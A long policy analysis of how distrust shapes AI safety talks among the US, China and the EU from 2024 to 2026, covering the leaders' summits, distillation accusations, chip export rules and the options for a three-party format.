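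The loss is larger for leaders than for specialists partly because leaders' meetings are so public. Ng's report from Shenzhen describes a brief hug at the foot of the aircraft stairs and a viral video of Xi holding Trump's wrist on an escalator. If Beijing broke a promise a month later, critics could use those pictures against Trump. Leaders are also expected to bring home results, which puts pressure on them to make concessions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might choose something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results. AI and chip controls are harder, so they may get less attention at a summit than they would from specialists. A failed summit would also be widely noticed, while experts can hold an unproductive meeting and try again a few months later.

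Higher rank also raises the gain, because a president can overrule ministries that would otherwise block a deal. The loss from an expert exchange is not always small. Specialists who explain how they test whether a model can help with biological weapons may reveal something useful to a weapons programme, so setting this loss at 1 assumes that they do not share their most sensitive results.

The threshold can fall even if trust does not rise. If careful preparation cut the possible loss from the leaders' meeting from 18 to 6, the threshold would drop to 0.5. Inspections can reduce the loss by exposing cheating before it does much damage. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that distrust may lead major powers to refuse inspections of sensitive AI sites, but points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep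 distrust. AI is harder to inspect in at least one respect, because developers can easily copy a model and, as Barnett notes, nobody has yet found a way to verify that every copy is gone.

Staying away from a meeting often carries a penalty, because refusing an invitation can offend the host or endanger a trade truce. The example above assumes no such penalty. If it were 3, the threshold for the leaders' meeting would fall from 0.75 to 0.625. This helps explain how Trump and Xi could meet three times in 2026 despite so much distrust over AI, since they also had trade and much else to discuss.

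### Accusations between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have each had plenty of reasons to trust the other less. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Before the May summit, the State Department asked American diplomats around the world to raise such copying with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations.

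The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and switched between ways of accessing it to avoid detection. He also said the company had bought servers with advanced Nvidia chips and probably used them in Thailand to train its models, according to DW (2026). Moonshot attributed the model's performance to its own design improvements. Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (quoted in Lawfare). Companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, can lose access to American chips, software and cloud services.

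In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the US had no evidence and that many American companies had trained models on Chinese ones. It said China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests but also wanted more dialogue on AI. Beijing was meanwhile considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026).

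The American position was narrower than the threat of sanctions suggested. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defended distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. The two governments could discuss how to distinguish legitimate distillation from such copying, but they would first have to agree on what Moonshot did.

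The worst-timed step was a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It aims to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to buy advanced chips, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will reach China illegally. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the department considers less of a threat.

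Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the US chip export restrictions economic coercion and said they went against the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to resolve the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

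Even this rule is weaker evidence of American intentions than Beijing might think. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, so the timing may have been a bargaining tactic. There was also a domestic motive, since reports had accused the Commerce Department of ignoring chip smuggling. But according to the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department helped restrict Chinese AI developers while he was responsible for talking to Beijing about AI safety. An American official could see the rule and the talks as separate policies, but a Chinese official who already suspected a trap would probably see them as parts of the same one.

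The US has also made conciliatory moves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the agency's licensing policy for certain chips bound for China. Both steps were of some value to Chinese companies, but they were weak signals because Washington could easily reverse them. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it.

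### Europe's disputes with both

The distrust between Brussels and Washington is more about who sets the rules for American technology companies than about fear of attack. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. In August, days after the two sides issued their joint statement on tariffs, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Act. Later that month the US barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

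These disputes make it risky for the EU to discuss AI rules with the US. EU officials have to consider whether an American request for "compatible" testing is an attempt to weaken the AI Act, and whether refusing it would bring tariffs on European cars. American officials may suspect that European safety rules are a way to tax or slow down US companies. Limiting the dialogue to testing methods would avoid some of these problems, but the Commission could still fine American developers while taking part in the talks.

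Europe's main grievances with China are rare earths and Russia. In 2025 Beijing extended to European companies the limits on rare earths and magnets that it was using against the US, and some companies suspended production. Even those that could get licences faced Chinese demands for customer lists and important intellectual property, according to *Just Showing Up* (2025), an analysis by the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank. Any Chinese request for data on AI safety would remind European officials of those demands.

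The EU also objects to China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine. Its 18th sanctions package against Russia included two regional Chinese banks, which alarmed senior Chinese banking officials. At a G7 meeting before the July 2025 summit with Xi, von der Leyen accused China of "dominance, dependency, and blackmail", and European officials said the summit could not succeed without progress on rare earth licences. The German Marshall Fund concluded that Europe should stop putting serious political effort into high-level dialogues to resolve its concerns with China. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, given the trade deal that Brussels and Beijing reached by October 2026. But the deal does not settle the argument over Russia, and China still controls the supply of rare earths.

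### A pause before talks

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue and to stop treating every AI development as part of their rivalry. Xiao criticizes Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for requesting technical talks without saying publicly what it wants from them.

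The obvious objection is that such a pause gives the other side a veto, since China could delay a US chip restriction by proposing a meeting. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and expected to meet again in December. A month's pause before each meeting would have covered a third of the year. Delay also weakens controls. Reuters reports that the Commerce Department's failure to replace an earlier rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. But that delay lasted well over a year, and Xiao is asking for a much shorter one.

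A short pause with fixed dates would answer much of the objection. It could cover only new restrictions, so both governments could keep enforcing existing ones. It would have to apply to Chinese limits on rare earths as well as American limits on chips. Either side could still act in an emergency after giving notice. Without such terms, Xiao's advice would favour Beijing, because Washington is the one that keeps adding controls on AI chips.

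A pause would make the meeting less damaging to attend, because neither leader would arrive just after his host or guest had publicly slighted him. Officials would also have less reason to spend the meeting on the latest grievance. But a pause would be a poor test of good faith, since a government planning new sanctions could easily wait two weeks. It is also not essential, since Xi received Trump in Shenzhen three days after the chip rule came out.

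## What happened when Washington and Beijing met, 2024 to 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen within about six months, so distrust does not reliably keep leaders apart. Their governments have also held official talks on AI since 2024. The results of each meeting give some idea of what distrust does prevent, though the sample is small and spans two very different American presidents.

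### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and China held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had met near San Francisco. The US sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra, a White House special assistant, and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials. The subject was military uses of AI, but the discussion drifted into politics and trade, which MacCarthy and Schonander blame on the mismatch between the delegations.

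The supporting Chinese agencies included the science and industry ministries, according to Geopolitechs, so Beijing probably had people in Geneva who knew the technology, even if they did not lead. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US limits on AI chips. A closer match in expertise between the delegations might not have helped much, since Chinese engineers would presumably have had the same instructions as the diplomats.

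Afterwards Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and started no joint project. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in writing global rules, which the US did not endorse. Both governments wanted to keep talking, but there is no sign that a second round took place before Biden left office.

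Biden and Xi produced one result in 2024. At their last meeting, during the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, it was the first time American and Chinese leaders had formally ruled out leaving a nuclear strike to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither government made its policy conditional on the other's, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

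Biden and Xi's statement that humans should control nuclear weapons required hardly any trust. Biden did not have to believe Xi, because the US had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of its arsenal. For the same reason, the statement required no real concession, and neither side offered the other a way to verify it.

### Two years without AI talks

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration showed little interest in reviving the AI talks, according to Geopolitechs. Chip exports and computing power took their place. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the outcome as a trade deal and listed semiconductors as a trade grievance. China was to stop the flow of chemicals for making fentanyl, remove its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers.

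The change of president in Washington explains this gap better than distrust does. So does the lack of an urgent reason to talk about AI, which lasted until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The two governments also distrusted each other in 2024, when they held AI talks, and in 2025 a trade war did not stop their leaders from meeting in Busan.

### Beijing, May 2026

Xi welcomed Trump to Beijing on 14 May, two years to the day after the Geneva talks, for the first visit by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. China also renewed the expired listings of more than 400 US beef facilities, and the two governments set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The fact sheet does not mention AI.

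The Chinese side also said little at first. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The new boards did not address it either. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists AI, military technology and export controls among the subjects left "outside the room".

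Trump and Xi had discussed AI all the same. In an interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to set up "when we are competing with each other". He had also talked to Xi about Nvidia's chips, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Beijing made the formal announcement, as it had more to gain from the publicity. On 19 May a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By then Washington had confirmed it only in television interviews with Trump and Bessent.

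The first talks took place another four months later. In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning the talks, which would be the first official AI dialogue under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected more restrictions on Chinese AI whatever the outcome. MacCarthy and Schonander repeated a rumour that Beijing would send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body. In the end, both governments assigned the talks to their trade negotiators.

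### New York and Washington, September 2026

Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York on Sunday 20 September. The official Chinese account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its headline and its last sentence, "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The rest covers economic and trade consultations, and the account names no AI specialist on either side.

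American sources give more detail. Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

Xi made a state visit to the US from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. Each government then published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list. China Central Television carried the Chinese list, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave its AI part in English.

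| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | In November |
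| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for AI incidents |

The White House reported an agreement on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not mention it and uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout. The difference does not change the scope of the talks. But if the two governments cannot publish a common name for their dialogue, they may struggle to agree on a definition of an incident. Without a joint text, either government can also later deny accepting a point that appears only in the other's version.

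The two texts match closely in substance, and both are vague. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, which some have compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, or what the two sides would have to tell each other. In mid-November the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So far the public has seen only an agreement to set up a channel.

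AI appears to have ranked low at the summit. It is the seventh of eight points on the Chinese list, after trade and drug enforcement and just before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries will also soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to a further item below the numbered points. That memorandum could be at least as useful as point seven in an accident involving military AI.

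The trade outcomes were more detailed. The leaders extended their tariff truce by two months, the governments agreed on a framework for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, still found no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who was more hopeful. He thought working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized", though that depends on whether the officials actually meet.

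Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The third meeting took place on 19 November, at the end of that year's APEC summit. Beijing had other reasons to be annoyed besides the new chip rule. The US had just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a reporter asked about it on 16 November, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. She added that the two sides were in touch about the leaders' meeting, China News Service reported. In Washington there was a spying allegation involving Nvidia's chief executive, which China's Foreign Ministry called "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).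 Bessent later said the subject did not come up between Trump and Xi.

The main AI result is known only from Bessent's account. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Reuters' report of the interview.

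His wording was loose. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a drone's choice of route. At another he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would not cover most uses of AI in war. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since a commander who approves a computer's recommendation in three seconds is involved in some sense. Military planners in both countries would need to know which version their presidents had in mind.

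The Chinese account of the meeting, a Xinhua report reproduced in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI's security risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". Trump calls for closer cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two presidents were still using different terms two months after the supposed agreement on terminology.

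Xi's general phrase is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. The omission is weak evidence against Bessent's account, because governments leave things out of these summaries for many reasons. In May the White House left AI out of its list of results, although the presidents had agreed to a dialogue. Still, Bessent had an interest in reporting an achievement, and Beijing has not published a matching statement. If he is right, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond the one from Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, though the wording from Shenzhen is less certain.

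On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). As with the incident channel, Trump's position does not really contradict Bessent's announcement, since an understanding about how two armies use AI imposes nothing on American companies. Such an understanding also creates no international body, so Kratsios could accept it too.

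Bessent remained distrustful despite the understanding. In the CNBC interview he argued that American AI companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### The November session and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Whether it took place depends on what counts as a session. The Korea Times wrote in September that "next exchange" probably referred to the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent's remarks before the trip support that reading. He said in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. He planned to consult the Chinese on "super intelligence" during the APEC summit, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster 凤凰网.

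There is no known report of a separate session. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions one. Officials may have met privately, but more likely the two governments treated the talks around the summit as the promised session. In that case, the November round took place among presidents and trade negotiators who also had tariffs, Taiwan and drugs to discuss. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but there is no public sign that they have begun.

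Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort near Miami. American officials had said before Shenzhen that they would not announce tariff cuts there, so the main business in Miami is left over from the autumn: the $30 billion package and the future of the truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

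No AI session in Miami has been announced, and the G20 is unlikely to provide one. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the US was cutting back the summit's agenda. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. The presidents could still confirm the Shenzhen understanding in a joint text or name the officials responsible for the incident channel. Either would take only a few lines, and observers would learn more about the dialogue from it than from another friendly photograph of the two presidents.

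### Why they met, and why so little came of it

Distrust did not stop the leaders from meeting. A plausible explanation is that trade gave them the reason to meet, so they needed less trust to do so, and that they added AI to an agenda they already had.

Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025 to make a trade deal. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) found that before the Beijing summit, too, China's aim was to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. The negotiators who were already handling tariffs then took on AI as well, and the AI talks followed the tariff timetable.

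Trade explains the 2024 meetings less well. In Geneva, officials met about AI alone, with no trade deal attached, and Biden and Xi met in Lima because both were attending APEC. Trade also does not explain why the presidents added AI to the agenda in 2026 after leaving it aside in 2025. The shock of Mythos explains that change better.

Distrust also helps explain the thin results. The two governments distrust each other on trade as well, yet they make quite specific promises about it, such as numbers of aircraft and tonnes of coal. Those promises are not always kept. In autumn 2025 the White House said that China would effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths. The following May, China was going to "address" American concerns about shortages, and in September the two countries were still working to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels". Still, Washington can count the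 shipments and raise tariffs if they fall short, whereas it has no comparable way to count the decisions that Chinese officers leave to software.

The AI results are roughly what one would expect from governments in that position. Two, from Lima and Shenzhen, are statements about each side's own conduct, which the governments can make without trusting each other. Another is a channel with no published obligations. Nothing agreed so far requires either government to rely on information from the other, such as safety test results.

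Motives other than distrust could also explain why the talks achieved so little. Trump dislikes AI rules in general and would probably reject most of them even if China did not exist. He also wants to win the AI race, and might refuse limits that could put the US lead at risk even if he trusted Xi completely. Either motive would be enough to keep the results small, even without distrust.

A president who merely dislikes rules has little reason to block an exchange of testing methods. If the exchange that Bessent expected takes place in the coming months, Trump's dislike of rules was probably a bigger obstacle than distrust. If it keeps being delayed, distrust becomes the more likely explanation, although trade negotiators trying to save a tariff truce may simply not have found the time.

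## The three-party format: what changes when the EU joins

The US and China have reached all their AI understandings so far, from Lima to Shenzhen, without European participation. Including the EU would change the bargaining because two parties could side against the third.

### Mediator, beneficiary or divider

In *Soziologie* (1908), the German sociologist Georg Simmel described three roles for someone who joins a pair. A mediator helps the other two reach their own agreement, partly by restating each side's demands without the anger. The *tertius gaudens*, or "rejoicing third", profits from a quarrel between the others, for instance because both want its support. A divider stirs up a quarrel to stop the other two from combining against it.

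The EU is poorly placed to mediate. Simmel thought a mediator had to be either detached from the dispute or equally concerned with both sides, but the EU has its own quarrels with each. Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) questioned whether neutrality makes a mediator credible. A mediator who only wants peace has a reason to tell both sides whatever will make them settle, so a friend who advises restraint is easier to believe. By this argument, Washington might believe a European assurance about China, although "friend" may be too strong after the disputes over digital rules. Beijing would have less reason to believe a European assurance about the US.

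Europe has already tried to use the US as leverage over China on trade, and China as leverage over the US on climate. *Hamburg G 20*, a 2017 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, concludes that this did not work because Beijing cared more about its relations with Washington. Before a summit in Brussels that June, Chinese negotiators had seemed ready to compromise on trade and investment, but they withdrew the concessions at the last moment and refused to sign a joint climate statement. The trade deal of October 2026 suggests that Beijing now takes Brussels more seriously on trade, but there has been no equivalent on AI.

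The US and China are more likely to divide the EU than the EU is to divide them. The EU's 27 governments have different interests in cars, chips and defence, which gives Washington and Beijing plenty of chances to play those governments off against each other.

### Two against one

In *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956), the American sociologist Theodore Caplow tried to predict which two members of a group of three would combine. He assumed that each wants to control as many of the others as possible, that the stronger can control the weaker, and that partners can add their strengths together. The result then depends on relative strength. Here are three cases with invented numbers:

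| Contest | US | China | EU | Caplow's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, with a large US lead | 6 | 3 | 2 | No coalition, since China and the EU together cannot outweigh the US |
| Advanced AI, with China close behind | 6 | 5 | 2 | The EU joins either the US or China |
| Market size | 4 | 3 | 3 | China and the EU combine |

If China narrows the gap in AI, the EU becomes more valuable as a partner even if it builds no models itself. Caplow's theory does not determine which partner the EU would choose. In a 1957 experiment by W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff, students played a board game in which the three players had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and the two weaker players teamed up most often.

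The theory leaves out a great deal, including NATO, shared values and the war in Ukraine. A dialogue also works by consent, so two governments cannot outvote the third. But they can isolate it, and each of the three has some reason to fear isolation.

Beijing may fear that the EU and US would side together against it. Brown notes that European governments heavily restricted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from 2020 after American pressure. The EU and US also set up their Trade and Technology Council partly to compete with China. A Chinese official might reasonably expect the two to arrive with a joint list of demands on AI.

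Washington may fear that the EU and China would side against it on regulation, though the events of 2017 suggest that this fear is exaggerated. European Council President António Costa told the UN General Assembly in September that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that month that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, while the US rejects global controls. In a three-way meeting, American officials could be alone on the question that matters most to Trump. Trump was also at odds with most of the G20 in 2017, over climate, but Beijing signalled before the Hamburg summit that it would not sign any declaration that isolated one member, according to ECFR.

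EU officials fear that the US and China will sacrifice the EU's interests to reach a deal. Joining the dialogue would let them see a bad deal coming, but might not let them stop it. If the US and China agreed on a testing method that clashed with the AI Act, the EU would have to accept it or take the blame for blocking an agreement between the two leading AI powers.

### What the EU could add to a deal

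James Sebenius, an American scholar of negotiation, argued in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that the number of parties and issues is itself negotiable. A deal is possible only if every party prefers it to no deal, so adding a party whose consent is necessary rules out some deals that the others would have accepted. But the new party may also make an agreement possible where none was before, by bringing something the others want or changing what happens if the talks fail.

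Adding the EU would make a common form for reporting AI incidents harder to write, because the form would have to fit the AI Act as well as American and Chinese practice. But the EU's AI Office can get documents from American and Chinese developers that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily get from the other's companies. Although the Act's confidentiality rules would limit what the Office could pass on, it could at least describe which tests developers use and where they fall short.

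Europe also has something to offer on chips, because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones. But if a three-way meeting took up access to those machines, an exchange on testing would become a negotiation over export controls, and the Dutch government, rather than the Commission, would make much of the decision.

### Trusting two partners at once

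A third party also makes it harder to reach the trust threshold, which in the earlier example was 0.75 for a leaders' meeting and about 0.33 for an expert exchange. If a government puts the probability of good faith at 0.8 for each partner and treats the two as independent, the probability that both act in good faith is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| Meeting | Threshold | Expected value with one partner (0.80) | Expected value with two partners (0.64) |
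|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meeting | 0.75 | 1.2 | −2.64 |
| Expert exchange | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.92 |

The expert exchange is worth attending with one or two partners, but the leaders' meeting is worth attending only with one. For three leaders to meet, each one's trust in each of the other two, expressed as a probability, would need to be about 0.87. If an American president's trust in Xi were 0.8, his trust in the EU would need to be about 0.94.

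This calculation assumes that one partner's bad faith is enough to cause the whole loss, which probably overstates the harm the EU could do. Washington would suffer much less if Brussels broke a promise to share test results than if Beijing misused them. The calculation also assumes that the EU adds nothing to the gain. To make up for the lower probability, the EU's presence would have to raise the gain from a successful leaders' meeting from 6 to just over 10.

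The two partners' good faith may not be independent either. Beijing might think that the US and EU, as allies, are either both sincere or both setting a trap. If their good faith always went together, the probability that both are sincere would be 0.8 and the leaders' meeting would be worthwhile again, though a correlation of about 0.69 would be enough. But partners who act in bad faith together can do more damage than one alone, and if the possible loss rose from 18 to more than 24, the meeting would not be worthwhile even with a perfect correlation. The correlation could also be negative, for instance if one partner saw the other's sincerity as a chance to take advantage. In the worst case, the probability would drop to 0.6.

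A trusted mediator could reduce the loss, for example by holding each government's documents until all three had handed theirs over. If this cut the loss from 18 to 9, the threshold would fall to 0.6, and a probability of 0.64 would be enough. The mediator would have to be a fourth party, such as Switzerland or Singapore, because the EU would also need reassurance.

### Who speaks for Europe

American and Chinese officials would first have to work out whom to deal with in the EU. Under the EU treaties, the Commission represents the Union abroad on most subjects, except foreign and security policy, where the European Council president and the EU's foreign policy chief do so. The member governments, through the Council of the EU, authorise formal negotiations. The Commission could send officials from its AI Office to an exchange on testing civilian models. An incident channel would be more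 complicated, because an AI attack on a power grid is a matter of national security, which is the responsibility of the member states.

The Ukraine peace talks show how many parties can end up representing Europe in a negotiation. On 13 November 2026, Costa announced that the EU institutions would form a negotiating team with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. He wanted Europe to speak with "one clear and united voice", according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The team nevertheless includes two EU presidents and five governments, one of them from outside the EU. Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*, cite EUobserver's view that this largely formalised an existing arrangement. The leaders left open whether to appoint a single envoy. The EU should find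 it easier to speak with one voice on AI rules, because it already has a common law on them.

Military AI would be no easier, since von der Leyen could not commit any European army to anything like the Shenzhen understanding. France, the EU's only nuclear power, would have to speak for itself on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons. A three-way agenda that included military AI would therefore have to involve member states, and the US and China would then be negotiating with several European parties at once.

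### Dublin and Pax Silica

The EU leaders' informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November was their first devoted to AI strategy, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were invited to brief them. Before the meeting, Costa had named international cooperation on AI governance as one of its aims, alongside competitiveness and "AI sovereignty", as The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) reported.

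The discussion was mostly about money and computing power. Von der Leyen expected to raise about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI models. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this plan had stalled. She said Europe's wider technological independence would require at least €500 billion in investment. Costa again stressed international cooperation on AI governance and said that the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. The EU is therefore unlikely to have a common position on three-way talks before then, and Trump and Xi expect to meet earlier, in Miami in December.

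*The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that Ukraine had pushed AI aside at an informal meeting of EU leaders and that Europe feared becoming a pawn. It also mocked the meeting for ending without a concluding document. This seems unfair, because such meetings usually end without formal conclusions, and Xinhua, also state-run, called this one the leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI. But the commentary has a point that Ukraine drew attention away from AI. Two American envoys met Ukraine's president the day before, and European leaders then had to spend part of their AI meeting on who would represent them in peace talks.

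Member states are also at odds with Washington over Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. In November the US wanted to turn it into a wider pact on economic security. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The pact was due for endorsement in San Francisco on 15 November, so it is presumably the supply chain agreement that a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the next day.

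European governments that joined an American chip alliance would hardly look independent in talks on AI, which would strengthen Beijing's fear that the EU and the US will side together against it. But Europeans and Chinese have both resisted the American vocabulary, which may reassure Beijing a little and annoy Washington. If some EU countries join the wider pact and others refuse, the EU will find it harder to present a single position to either government.

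### Toys and container ships

The three powers have held regular three-way meetings on more ordinary subjects. On 17 November 2008, the EU's consumer affairs commissioner, the head of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and a Chinese vice-minister held their first summit on product safety in Brussels. They signed a joint statement and agreed to work on tracing products, toy standards, sharing expertise and joint enforcement, according to Xinhua's *EU, China, US step up co-op on product safety* (2008). This shows that the format can work, and it is consistent with Brown, who was writing about higher-level summits.

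The summit followed a wave of toy recalls in 2007 and earlier two-way cooperation, which the news site EUbusiness (2008) describes in a briefing. European and American regulators had exchanged information under agreed guidelines since 2005. From 2006, Chinese inspectors had direct access to European alerts about dangerous Chinese goods. By the time of the summit, they had investigated 599 alerts and taken action, such as export bans, in 51% of cases. In many of the remaining cases they could not find the company responsible, which helps explain why the three wanted better ways to trace products.

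They then met roughly every two years, taking turns as host. In 2012 they promised to share experience and data from port inspections as far as their laws allowed, according to CPSC (2012). In 2018 each side promised to offer online sellers a website explaining its safety rules, according to CPSC's *Sixth Consumer Product Safety Trilateral Summit Joint Press Statement* (2018). This was ten days before Trump's first tariffs of the trade war with China took effect.

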